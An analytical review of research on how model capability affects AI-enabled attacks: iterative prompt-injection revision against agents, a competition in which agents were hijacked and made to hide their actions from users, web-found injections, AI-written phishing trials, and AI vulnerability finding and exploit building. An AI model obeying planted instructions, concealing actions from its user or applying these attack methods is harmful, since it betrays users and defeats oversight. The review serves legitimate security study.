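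An attacker who gets 64 attempts instead of one will succeed more often, but repetition can't explain the whole increase. Against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the original injections succeeded in 4% of tasks, and the revised ones had succeeded in 79% by the eighth attempt. If the original text had an independent 4% chance of success on each attempt, eight attempts would have succeeded in only 28% of tasks (1 − 0.96^8). The remaining 56 attempts raised the rate from 79% to 94%.

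Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the revisions. Claude Opus 4.7 also studied each failed attempt and suggested what to change. Chen and colleagues didn't report results for each model, so the experiment is strong evidence that revision works but doesn't show how capable the reviser has to be. If DeepSeek V3.1, an open-weight model from 2025, did as well as the other two, blocking access to newer models would do little to stop such attacks. Even then, DeepSeek V3.1's success might have depended on the advice from Claude Opus 4.7.

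*IterInject* (2026) also found that revision accounts for nearly all successes. Its attacker succeeded in 635 of 992 cases across four target models, and the starting text alone would have succeeded in 19 of those cases. The first success came at about the third version on average, and before the second for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the easiest target.

Anyone who tests an agent only with a list of known injections will therefore get a falsely reassuring result.

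### Are more capable targets safer?

A model's capability is a poor guide to how well it resists hijacking, so giving an agent a more capable model may not protect it. GLM-5.3 outscored Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at building exploits, but the weakest attacker in Google's experiment hijacked it 92% of the time.

The largest body of evidence comes from a public competition reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, competing for a share of $40,000 in prizes. To succeed, they had to make the agent do something harmful and keep it from mentioning this in its reply to the user. One task was to make an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave the message out of its summary.

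The participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures look low next to Google's because they are shares of all attempts, whereas Google counted a scenario as a success if any attack worked. Participants found at least one successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

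Models with higher scores on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science exam, were slightly harder to hijack. The correlation was −0.31, but with only 13 models, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about 30% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the exam, but participants hijacked Gemini almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. Within the Claude family, more capable models were also harder to hijack, though all the rates were below 1.5%.

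The pattern is similar for attacks that researchers wrote in advance. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models by planting 56 kinds of attack in the files and program output that agents read while doing computing tasks. The models' average attack success rates ranged from 3% to 42%, and their correlation with the models' scores on the MMLU-Pro exam was only −0.28. The 3% was for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose runs often stopped early because they hit a spending limit, so the low rate isn't good evidence that the model is safe.

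The link is weak partly because an agent has to be fairly competent to carry out an attacker's instructions. In the same tests, attackers hijacked GPT-5 in 26% of runs and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in only 8%. GPT-5 often followed the planted instructions as if they were a normal part of the job, then finished the user's task as well. In the experiment by Korgul and colleagues, just 17% of the attacks on Llama 4 Maverick succeeded, but the model could complete only 22% of its tasks even when nobody was attacking it.

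Developers' training against injections works in the opposite direction. In a test on compliance documents, *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) found average attack success rates of 90% against the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, 56% against GPT-4o and 11% against Claude Sonnet 5. A recent, well-defended model will therefore usually resist injections better than an old, small one, but this doesn't help much in choosing between two recent models with similar exam scores.

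Attacks that work on well-defended models tend to work on poorly defended ones too, but rarely the other way round. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model in the competition. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models, depending on the model. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, worked against Claude Opus 4.5. Korgul and colleagues used a different measure and found the same asymmetry. On average, another model was also fooled on 83% of the tasks in which an injection had fooled GPT-5, but on only 39% of those in which one had fooled DeepSeek-R1, the easiest of their targets.

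One skilled attacker can supply attacks to many unskilled ones. A single participant in the competition submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Participants could adapt a success on one model for use against others, so the competition may overstate how easily attacks transfer between models. Attacks also become less effective over time. According to Kurakin and colleagues, attacks from the competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They remain useful against agents whose owners haven't switched to such a model.

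### Injections on the public web

Criminals don't yet seem to be using the best methods researchers have published. In April 2026, Google reported on a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. Google's researchers first looked for typical phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. They then used Gemini to judge whether each suspicious passage belonged on its page, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection.

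Many of the real injections were pranks, such as an instruction for AI assistants to change their tone. Others were instructions to recommend a business, add context to a summary or stay away from the site. A small number were attempts to steal data or delete the user's files. Google considered these attempts crude and thought the ones to delete files were unlikely to succeed. Chen and colleagues, who collected injections mostly from real websites, similarly found that they rarely worked without revision.

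The search may have missed better injections, because it looked for familiar phrases and the archive leaves out most social media. In the same week, the security company Forcepoint published the results of its own search, which found hidden instructions for PayPal payments. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Forcepoint found the same templates on several websites and took this as a sign of organised tools, although neither company found a sophisticated coordinated campaign.

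Attackers have since made more attempts to make money. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments. By August, criminals were developing tools for this kind of attack, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). Buyers of such tools wouldn't have to find an attack themselves, and might not need a good attacker model.

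Google also repeated its search on several monthly versions of the archive. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects them to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more useful and attacks become cheaper. It didn't publish the counts, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands.

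## Do better models write phishing emails that more people click?

No published trial appears to have changed only the model that writes the phishing emails and counted the clicks. The existing trials suggest that a better model adds little to an email sent unchanged to everyone, but might add a good deal to one written for a particular reader. A direct comparison is harder to run on people than on an AI agent, which researchers can attack thousands of times and reset after each attempt. People remember the last fake email, and employers rarely let outsiders deceive their staff just to compare two models.

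### Four kinds of email at one university

The most informative trial is *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, in which Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent phishing emails to the 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. A web search for each employee's email address found public information about 4,010 of them. Of these, 3,310 received spear phishing emails written by AI models, 100 received spear phishing emails written by a human expert, and 600 received one of two generic emails. The remaining employees also received a generic email, because the search found no information about them that could be used to personalize one.

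One generic email was a fake password reset, adapted from a template the university had used in earlier training. The other was an invitation to a survey about communication at the university. GPT-4o wrote three drafts of it, and the researchers chose the best. The AI spear phishing used only small open-weight models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They condensed the search results into a profile of each person, picked a plausible sender and wrote the email, which was typically about a conference, a seminar or a possible collaboration.

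| Email | Clicked / delivered | Click rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generic, human-written | 79 / 1,918 | 4.1% | 3.3–5.1% |
| Generic, by GPT-4o | 65 / 1,735 | 3.7% | 3.0–4.7% |
| Spear phishing, by small models | 330 / 3,177 | 10.4% | 9.4–11.5% |
| Spear phishing, by a human expert | 24 / 99 | 24.2% | 17–34% |

(Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the small models, but that is a share of the emails sent, while their other three rates are shares of the emails delivered.)

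The small models' emails got more clicks than GPT-4o's because they included details about the reader, not because they were better written. In early tests, small models often failed to produce a well-structured email, so the researchers trained the one that wrote the emails on invented examples from GPT-4o. This training was the only step that used a stronger model, so an attacker who downloaded the trained copy would not need GPT-4o.

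Comparing 10.4% with roughly 4% exaggerates the effect of tailoring, though. Most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information about them, who clicked on generic emails less often than other employees did. Among employees with public information, 32 of 547 (5.9%) clicked on a generic email. Tailoring therefore multiplied the click rate by about 1.8 (margin of error about 1.3 to 2.5), which is too large an effect to be chance but smaller than the near-tripling that Czybik and colleagues report.

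### More information didn't always help

The researchers also divided the people with public information into three groups by the length of their profiles. Setting the spear phishing beside the generic emails that went to the same groups gives a surprising result:

| Length of profile | Generic emails | Spear phishing by small models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 5.5% | 12.7% |
| Medium | 6.6% | 12.1% |
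| Long | 5.5% | 6.3% |

Tailoring roughly doubled the click rate for people with short and medium profiles but had almost no effect on people with long ones. People with long profiles don't seem to have been more careful in general, since they clicked on generic emails about as often as the others did. But each group's click rate for generic emails is based on only 10 to 12 clicks, so a modest difference in caution could have gone unnoticed.

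Czybik and colleagues think the models handled long profiles badly, paraphrasing and drifting off the subject, whereas short profiles forced them to stick to the few known facts. Their evidence is weak. The most frequent words in the profile and the finished email had almost no overlap in 70% of cases for long profiles, compared with 62% for medium and 65% for short ones, which is a small difference given that the click rate halved. Another possible explanation is that people with long profiles are mostly senior academics, who have learned to ignore dubious conference invitations because they get so many.

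If the models were at fault, a better model might do much better with the same information. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *Engineered Persuasion*. They asked 180 working adults in the US for details about their jobs and had GPT-4o write each of them eight phishing emails at four levels of detail, from the workplace's name alone to a coworker and a shared project. The odds that a person would choose to open the link rose by 28% with each level, roughly doubling from the lowest to the highest.

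Participants in this survey supplied the details about themselves, so these were mostly right, whereas the university attackers had to rely on web searches. When a detail was wrong or vague, or didn't suit the supposed sender, participants called the email suspicious. A model that is better at telling two people with the same name apart, or at leaving out a doubtful fact, could therefore get more clicks without writing better sentences. The participants knew that every email was fake and only said what they would do, so the survey is better evidence about which details convince people than about how many would click.

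Participants who didn't intend to click also reported the more detailed emails less often and deleted them more often. If real employees do the same, security teams will take longer to learn about a well-tailored attack, even when it gets no extra clicks.

### How much better was the human expert?

The human expert, a senior security researcher, got more than twice the click rate of the small models without having better sources. The expert spent five minutes per person looking through five websites and two minutes writing. The expert's 95% interval starts at 17%, well above the small models' 10.4%. So better-tailored emails could have gotten more clicks at this university, and a stronger model might have achieved some of that increase.

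But one author wrote all 100 emails, and the interval accounts only for chance in who received them. Another expert might have managed 15% or 35%. The result shows that at least one person can do better than the small models, but not that a frontier model would. Czybik and colleagues had ChatGPT write profiles of a few volunteers and judged these profiles better than the local models' profiles, but they sent no emails based on them.

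The case that generic phishing is saturated rests on even fewer texts, one email written by a human and one by GPT-4o. Their click rates were nearly equal, but the emails were about different things. A cleverer pretext might have drawn more clicks than either, whether a person or a model wrote it. Staff had also seen password-reset emails much like the one in this test during the university's 2024 training, when 5% to 7% clicked.

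*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) provides better evidence that the wording no longer matters much. The researchers had five models write nearly 18,000 phishing emails based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people, and had other AI models judge them. Practically every email from all five models passed as natural writing, including those from Gemma 7B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, compared with only about half of a sample of real phishing emails. The models differed much more in how often the supposed sender was believable, from 57% of emails for Llama 3.3 to 88% for GPT-4.

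This is close to the comparison missing from the click trials, since all five models had essentially the same instructions. But nobody received the emails, and the models could decline to write one when they had too little information. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote 1,423 emails and Gemma 7B wrote 5,045, so Gemini's average probably leaves out many of the hard cases. The ranking also doesn't follow model size, since the judges found 96% of Gemma 7B's emails persuasive but only 78% of those from the much larger Llama 3.3.

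### What a click is worth

A week before the emails started, the university warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming and told them to delete anything suspicious. This probably lowered all four click rates, perhaps unevenly, because a password reset looks more like typical phishing than a seminar invitation does. Ordinary training seems to make little difference, though. Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation and found no significant link between recent annual training and falling for the emails. But a warning just before a test may well have a stronger effect than a yearly course.

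The researchers also arranged for the university's spam filter to let all their emails through. When they tested the filter on the attacks, it flagged 1 of 3,949 emails, so the wording almost never gave them away. They note that the filter could have caught the campaign by looking for the sender names, which they had reused. Any real attacker who sends thousands of emails also has to avoid being detected through such repetition, and a model that writes better doesn't help with that.

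A bigger difficulty is that a click may be more likely to lead to a stolen password with some emails than with others. Someone who follows a password-reset link already expects to type in a password, while someone who follows a link to a seminar may just be curious and might leave when the page asks for a login. The few spear phishing victims who answered a survey afterwards rated curiosity as their strongest motive. The links in this trial led straight to an explanation, so nobody knows how many people would have gone on to give anything away. The tailored emails could have more than twice the click rate and still yield few extra passwords, or passwords that are useless without a second login step.

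### Higher click rates in a smaller trial

In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues found far higher click rates with models from 2024. They divided 101 volunteers, mostly students and others connected to universities, into four groups. The click rate was 12% for a reworked spam email, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 56% for emails by the same model with human corrections. GPT-4o had gathered the information about each person.

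These people were much easier targets than the German employees. They had signed up for a study, in return for a $5 gift card or donation, and expected to receive "targeted marketing emails", so an unfamiliar message with a link was unlikely to surprise them. They had also told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, which helped the software find the right person. Even the reworked spam was clicked about three times as often as the generic emails in Germany. The 54% click rate is therefore a poor predictor of what would happen in an ordinary inbox, and is weak evidence of whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes better phishing emails than the small models did.

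The tie between the AI and the experts is also uncertain. With about 25 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for each group's click rate runs from roughly 35% to 71%. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link accidentally appeared in a different format, and 72% of those recipients clicked. About 5 of the other 13 clicked, or 38%. If the different format attracted clicks, the AI may have outperformed the experts, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance.

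The experts in this trial wrote about a research project broad enough to suit many fields, while the AI mentioned each person's own work. In the German trial, the expert tailored every email to its recipient and easily beat the AI. The two trials fit the idea that tailoring matters more than whether a human or an AI writes the email, but they differ in too many other ways to prove it.

Chen, Wu and colleagues' 2026 version of *SoK*, a review of research on AI-written phishing, cites an industry report for click rates of 54% for AI-enabled operations and 12% for traditional campaigns. The report probably took these figures from this experiment, since they are the same. If so, a result from 101 volunteers is being presented as a description of real crime.

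### Do newer models get more clicks?

Another small trial did count clicks separately for each model. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent emails written by several AI models to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of them (11%) clicked on at least one. Because most people received more than one email, the rate per email was about 4.5%. The volunteers clicked on 8 of 91 emails from Meta's models, 3 of 83 from Grok, 1 of 22 from Claude, and none of the 40 from DeepSeek or the 33 from GPT.

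The trial shows that a model doesn't have to be the most capable one available to deceive some people. Meta's models aren't necessarily the best at phishing, because the emails followed different templates, and the offer of free coffee in one of them may explain some of the clicks. A model with no clicks in 40 emails could also still have a true click rate of about 7%.

The strongest evidence that newer AI gets more clicks comes from Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Now Outsmarts Humans in Spear Phishing, Analysis Shows*, Hoxhunt has repeatedly compared AI-written phishing emails with emails by its own experts. The AI's click rate was 31% lower than the experts' in 2023, 10% lower in 2024 and 24% higher in March 2025. If tailored phishing had already been as effective as it could be in 2023, the AI should not have overtaken the experts.

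But the company also changed how it used the models. In 2023 it prompted ChatGPT, and by 2024 it had built its own phishing agent. The improvement could come from newer models, better software around them, or both.

The reversal looks less dramatic in the underlying click rates, because the AI overtook the humans without getting a higher click rate than before. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) points out that the rate for human-written emails fell from 4.2% to 2.25% over the two years. The AI's rate ended at 2.78%, slightly below where it had started.

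Everyone in these tests was a Hoxhunt customer in regular training, and they may have become more suspicious of all phishing. In that case, the AI must have improved a lot just to keep its click rate level. Or they may have learned to recognise the kind of email that Hoxhunt's experts write, which would make the AI look better by comparison even if it hadn't improved. Sending the 2023 AI emails again in 2025 would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but nobody seems to have done it.

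A trial comparing models, with everything else held constant, would need only about 400 recipients per model to have an 80% chance of detecting whether a frontier model closes half the gap between the small models and the human expert in Germany. Detecting a gain of two percentage points would take about 4,000. Heiding and colleagues considered comparing models in their trial of 101 people but rightly decided that the groups would be too small.

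### What political persuasion adds

Researchers have compared many more models at changing people's political opinions than at writing phishing emails, because they can run persuasion experiments openly. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 25,982 people, some of whom read short messages that 24 models had written on ten US policy issues. On average, a message moved its readers' opinions by about 6 percentage points towards the position it argued for. The best small models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, did about as well as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which were frontier models at the time.

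The researchers describe this as "sharply diminishing returns", but that depends on how one counts. In their fitted line, each tenfold increase in model size adds about 2.9 points. A typical model with 7 billion parameters would move opinion by about 3.6 points and one with 300 billion by about 8.4, which is a large difference. Small models generally did much worse than large ones, though the best small ones kept up.

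Small models were less persuasive mainly because they sometimes wrote incoherently, wandered off topic or argued for the wrong side. After Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for these faults, model size no longer made a significant difference. A phishing attacker could avoid much of the problem by choosing a good small model or discarding bad messages. The frontier models already had perfect scores for staying on topic, so the researchers expected little further gain from larger models, at least for single messages.

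*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI models could change the minds of 76,977 people in the UK. Talking with a model moved opinion 41% to 52% more than reading a message from the same model did. Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points to the shift in opinion. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, presumably because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial, most expensive stage.

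This later training, called post-training, can also make up for small size. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change a person's mind. Llama-3.1-8B then wrote at least 12 replies at every turn, and the second model picked which one to send. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o. But the second model was a version of GPT-4o, so the experiment doesn't show that a laptop could do this alone.

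Tailoring the arguments to each person added only 0.4 points. This need not contradict the phishing trials, because correctly naming a project or coworker in a phishing email suggests that the sender knows the reader. An argument about the minimum wage doesn't become more believable because its author knows the reader's age.

More recent models differ in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven of them in conversations across two experiments with 19,145 people in total. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the share of people on the side it argued for by about 17 percentage points and Grok 4 by about 11, with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in between. In the first experiment, all the models were also more persuasive than a campaign video on immigration, though the video lasted under a minute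 and the conversations usually ran to seven turns.

Chen, Kalla and Le tested no weak or old models, so their data don't establish their conclusion that recent gains in general ability have made models much more persuasive. The instructions mattered at least as much as the choice of model. GPT-5 moved opinion by about 20 points when simply asked to persuade, and by 11 when told to rely on information. Claude and Grok did slightly better when told to rely on information.

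Changing a political opinion is harder than getting a click, so these results carry over to phishing only loosely. They do suggest looking for an advantage from better models in scams that depend on weeks of believable replies, which give a weak model many more chances to contradict itself. Researchers have barely tested models on such scams. Czybik and colleagues and Heiding and colleagues sent single emails, as did almost everyone else who has counted clicks.

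### What a message costs

In an early IBM test, a model wrote a phishing email in five minutes, a task that normally took IBM's team about 16 hours. The team's email still did slightly better, with a click rate of 14% against 11%. Tailored emails have since become cheap to produce as well. Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 on 4,010 of them, or 3 cents each, mostly to rent a graphics processor for two days. Heiding and colleagues paid about 4 cents per email for commercial models. A criminal would therefore save almost no money by using a small local model, and the main reason to choose one would be to hide the work from the AI company.

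Heiding and colleagues also estimated what phishing earns. They assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a theft, a rate taken from ordinary online marketing, and that each theft brings in $136, which makes a click worth about $3.20. Their headline finding that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable depends partly on counting 15 minutes of labour for every copy of the generic email. A real scammer writes such an email once and sends it to thousands of people. Without labour costs, the generic email in their trial would earn about 36 cents per recipient and the AI-written one about $1.67, roughly a fivefold advantage.

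In the more realistic German results, tailoring by the small models brought in about 4.5 extra clicks per 100 emails. Under the same assumptions, those clicks would be worth $14, and the computing cost $3. At the lowest theft rate that Heiding and colleagues considered, 0.6% of clicks, they would be worth less than $4, and the tailoring would barely pay for itself.

The human expert got about 14 more clicks per 100 emails than the small models did. The extra clicks are worth about $44, but the expert needed nearly 12 hours, which works out to less than $4 an hour. Few people with that skill would work for so little. A model that matched the expert would bring in the same extra $44 without the labour, so an attacker could pay more than ten times the current 3 cents per email and still earn more than with the small models.

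## How much of computer hacking needs a frontier model?

Some steps of a computer break-in require a frontier model, while others hardly need AI at all. An attacker can look for a new flaw in the target's software, confirm it and build an exploit for it, or use a published exploit or a weak password instead. Once inside, most attackers still have to get from the first machine to one that holds something valuable. In the tests and incidents of 2026, the best models were far ahead of cheap ones at building exploits for well-defended software. Their lead at finding flaws was much less clear, and attackers didn't need them to get past weak passwords.

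Much of the evidence on finding and exploiting flaws came out of a dispute over whether cheap models could already do what Anthropic reported Claude Mythos Preview had done. In April 2026 Anthropic said the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software before, in Anthropic's words, "models with similar capabilities become broadly available".

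### Finding a flaw

AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws, responded within two days. It gave eight cheap models the code containing two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, one in FreeBSD and one in OpenBSD, both free operating systems. All eight detected the FreeBSD flaw, which had gone unnoticed for 17 years. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fully explained the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. Kimi K2 partly explained it, and Qwen3 32B classified the code as robust.

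In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort concludes that the advantage in AI security lies in the system around the model, not the model itself. Fort founded AISLE, which sells such a system. The company published the models' full answers, so the results are easy to check. The amount of help the models had is a bigger problem than AISLE's commercial interest.

Each model saw only the function (a short, self-contained piece of code) that contained the flaw, along with an explanation of what the function was for. For OpenBSD, the prompt also hinted at the behaviour that caused the problem. Fort acknowledges both points and calls the results an upper limit on what these models would manage on their own. FreeBSD's core has about 7.5 million lines of code, so finding the right function is a large part of the task.

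Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, repeated the test without this help in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). Its researchers gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and told them to find the vulnerability. In 80 runs, the models named the faulty function as their main finding only three times and never fully explained either flaw.

But three of the five models were among the best public models of the time, and they did hardly better than the other two. GPT-5.4 had two of the three near-successes, and the cheaper Qwen 3.6-plus had the third. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. The task was clearly hard without help, but these results don't show that stronger models were better at it. Semgrep did not test Mythos Preview.

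The models did much better when Semgrep showed them only the faulty function, with no hint about what was wrong. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the FreeBSD flaw in all eight runs, and Qwen 3.6-plus in seven. Gemini missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight runs, but the other four models identified at least part of its cause every time, though they rarely explained it completely. Semgrep's own tables suggest that showing models the right function was often enough, although its headline is that they can't find these flaws without "extremely revealing hints".

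A simple program can do that by showing a cheap model every piece of code in turn. Fort describes one such scanner in *System Over Model*. For each file, the model first writes a briefing on what the code does. It then looks for flaws, guided by examples of common types, and finally reviews its findings several times to remove mistakes.

AISLE ran six models three times each on the file with the FreeBSD flaw, and they found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. GPT-5.4 found it in all three runs, compared with two of eight in Semgrep's test on the same file. With so few runs, the difference could be luck, but it fits Fort's argument that the surrounding software matters. However, AISLE already knew about this flaw when it built the scanner, and it tuned the prompts to the broad family of flaws that includes this one.

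Finding flaws that nobody knew about is a fairer test. AISLE ran the scanner over FreeBSD's entire core, about 35,000 files, using GPT-5.4-nano, then OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model. After ten hours it had hundreds of findings. AISLE checked the 30 to 40 most promising, and several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the project's security team began investigating another that seems to have been in the code for 26 years. AISLE's scans and tests cost less than $100 in total.

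A very cheap model can therefore help to find unknown flaws in important software. It may not have found them alone, because AISLE used coding assistants to check the findings and Fort doesn't say which models those ran on. The scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 flaws that AISLE had earlier discovered in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The OpenBSD flaw isn't among the four targets in Fort's results.

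Fort also concludes that no single model is best at everything. But GPT-5.4, the most expensive of the six, gave the right answer in all 12 of its runs, while GPT-5.4-nano did so in 8 of 12.

It remains unclear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looked at 21 organisations and found that, after the model's release, the number of serious flaws they recorded rose to 262% above the 2025 level by May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they searched much harder. In curl, a file-transfer tool that other AI scanners had already combed through, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

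XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration tests (authorised break-ins that look for weak points), compared models under the same conditions. It had them attack websites with known flaws and counted a success only when the model proved it could use the flaw. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Mythos for Offensive Security* that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. If Opus had missed 30 in 100, for example, Mythos Preview would have missed about 17. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller.

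That lead is also expensive. XBOW expected Mythos Preview to cost five times as much as an Opus model, and found that running a different model for longer could uncover more for less money. This is again the effect of retries, but among expensive models. XBOW published no comparable result for a small open-weight model, which might have found much less.

### Telling real flaws from false alarms

After AISLE published its first results, a reader gave the repaired version of the FreeBSD function to GPT-OSS-20b, one of the eight cheap models, and it still reported a flaw. AISLE then tested seven of its models on both versions, nearly always three times per version. They reported a flaw in all 20 runs on the faulty code and in 13 of 19 runs on the repaired code. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 reported a flaw in every run on both versions.

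If a model always warns of a flaw, its warning alone is no evidence that the code is faulty, even if the model explains real flaws correctly. Suppose one function in 1,000 is faulty, and a model flags every faulty function and 68% of the sound ones, as in AISLE's test. There would then be about 680 false alarms for each real flaw. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because the sound functions in the test had just been repaired and still looked a lot like faulty ones.

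The review step in AISLE's scanner helped a great deal. With it, the six models wrongly reported the repaired flaw in only 1 of 18 runs, though that figure covers false alarms about just one flaw. Across all of FreeBSD, hundreds of findings passed the review, and Fort admits that many of the model's judgements there were wrong.

Checking findings takes a lot of time even with the best models. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Anthropic used Mythos Preview on 281 open-source projects and had found 23,019 possible flaws by May 22. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 1,726 (91%) to be real, and the projects had released fixes for 97. If the firms started with the most convincing cases, the share of real flaws among the remaining 21,119 will be lower.

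When 91% of reported flaws are real, a reviewer has to check about 1.1 reports to find a real one, but would have to check ten from a cheap model that is right one time in ten. Epoch AI thinks fewer false alarms may be Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws, partly because the model can test a suspected flaw by building an exploit for it.

Attackers need human reviewers less than defenders do, because defenders want to know about every serious flaw and have to persuade a maintainer that each one is worth fixing. An attacker may need only one flaw, and can discard any finding that doesn't make a test copy of the program misbehave. False alarms then waste mostly computing time, as long as the model can write the input that triggers a real flaw.

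### Building a working exploit

Cheap models can sometimes trigger a flaw, but taking over a well-defended program is much harder. For ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley tested nine models on 41 known flaws in Chrome. Each model had three runs per flaw, of up to 300 turns each. For seven of the models, the table shows the number of flaws on which each model reached each stage in at least one run. The sandbox is a barrier inside the browser meant to contain the damage from a flaw.

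| Model | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Ran its own code | Average cost per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5.41 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6.49 |
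| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.77 |

The last three are open-weight models. They triggered between 6 and 16 of the flaws, so they could confirm a fair number of findings even in a browser. Beyond that point they achieved almost nothing. The other public models got further but never finished. (The two models missing from the table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, didn't get past the sandbox either.)

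Better software around the model made only a small difference at the top. When Lee and Brumley ran GPT-5.5 inside OpenAI's own coding tool, it completed one exploit. That run cost $17.80, while a Mythos Preview exploit of the same flaw typically cost $43. A cheaper model can evidently be better value on the rare flaw it can exploit.

With enough tries, a cheap model could match Mythos Preview's cost per working exploit even if it succeeded far less often. Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two runs out of three on the flaws that it exploited, so its success rate over all runs was somewhere near 30%, and a working exploit cost about $700. At $5.41 a run, Kimi K2.6 would match that if it succeeded once in 130 runs. It had only 123 runs, too few to rule this out, but it never got beyond triggering the flaw in any of them, and the harder stages come after that. Runs also stalled at very different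 points instead of mostly running out of turns, so Lee and Brumley doubt that the weaker models just needed a bigger budget.

A second test, ExploitGym, found a similar gap. It contains 898 known flaws in Chrome, Linux and many smaller programs. Cheng and colleagues report that, with a two-hour limit and some standard protections switched off, Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 of the flaws and Opus 4.6 for 15. Opus 4.6 was a frontier model in February. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit building, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a range of 3 to 13 months.

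The gap was narrower on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. In a simulation using 12 contracts that criminals had robbed, Mythos Preview stole $35 million and the next-best model about $20 million. The comparison included only Anthropic models, so it doesn't show how well cheap open-weight models would do.

This is consistent with AISLE's tests. AISLE asked its models to describe how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and several gave plausible plans, but nobody turned the plans into working code. Fort accepts that building exploits may depend more on frontier models, but argues that defenders need to do it less often than they need to find and fix flaws. An attacker who wants to use a new flaw still has to build an exploit for it.

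The May results are also out of date. Cheng and colleagues expected models as good as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. By November, according to Kurakin and colleagues, the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench. If that score is the average share of the 16 achievements a model earns, a model could in theory reach 56% without ever getting past the sandbox. So we can't tell from the score how many complete exploits GLM-5.3 built, but it is a big step up from GLM 5.1, which got beyond triggering the flaw in only 3 of 41 cases.

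### Getting in without a new flaw

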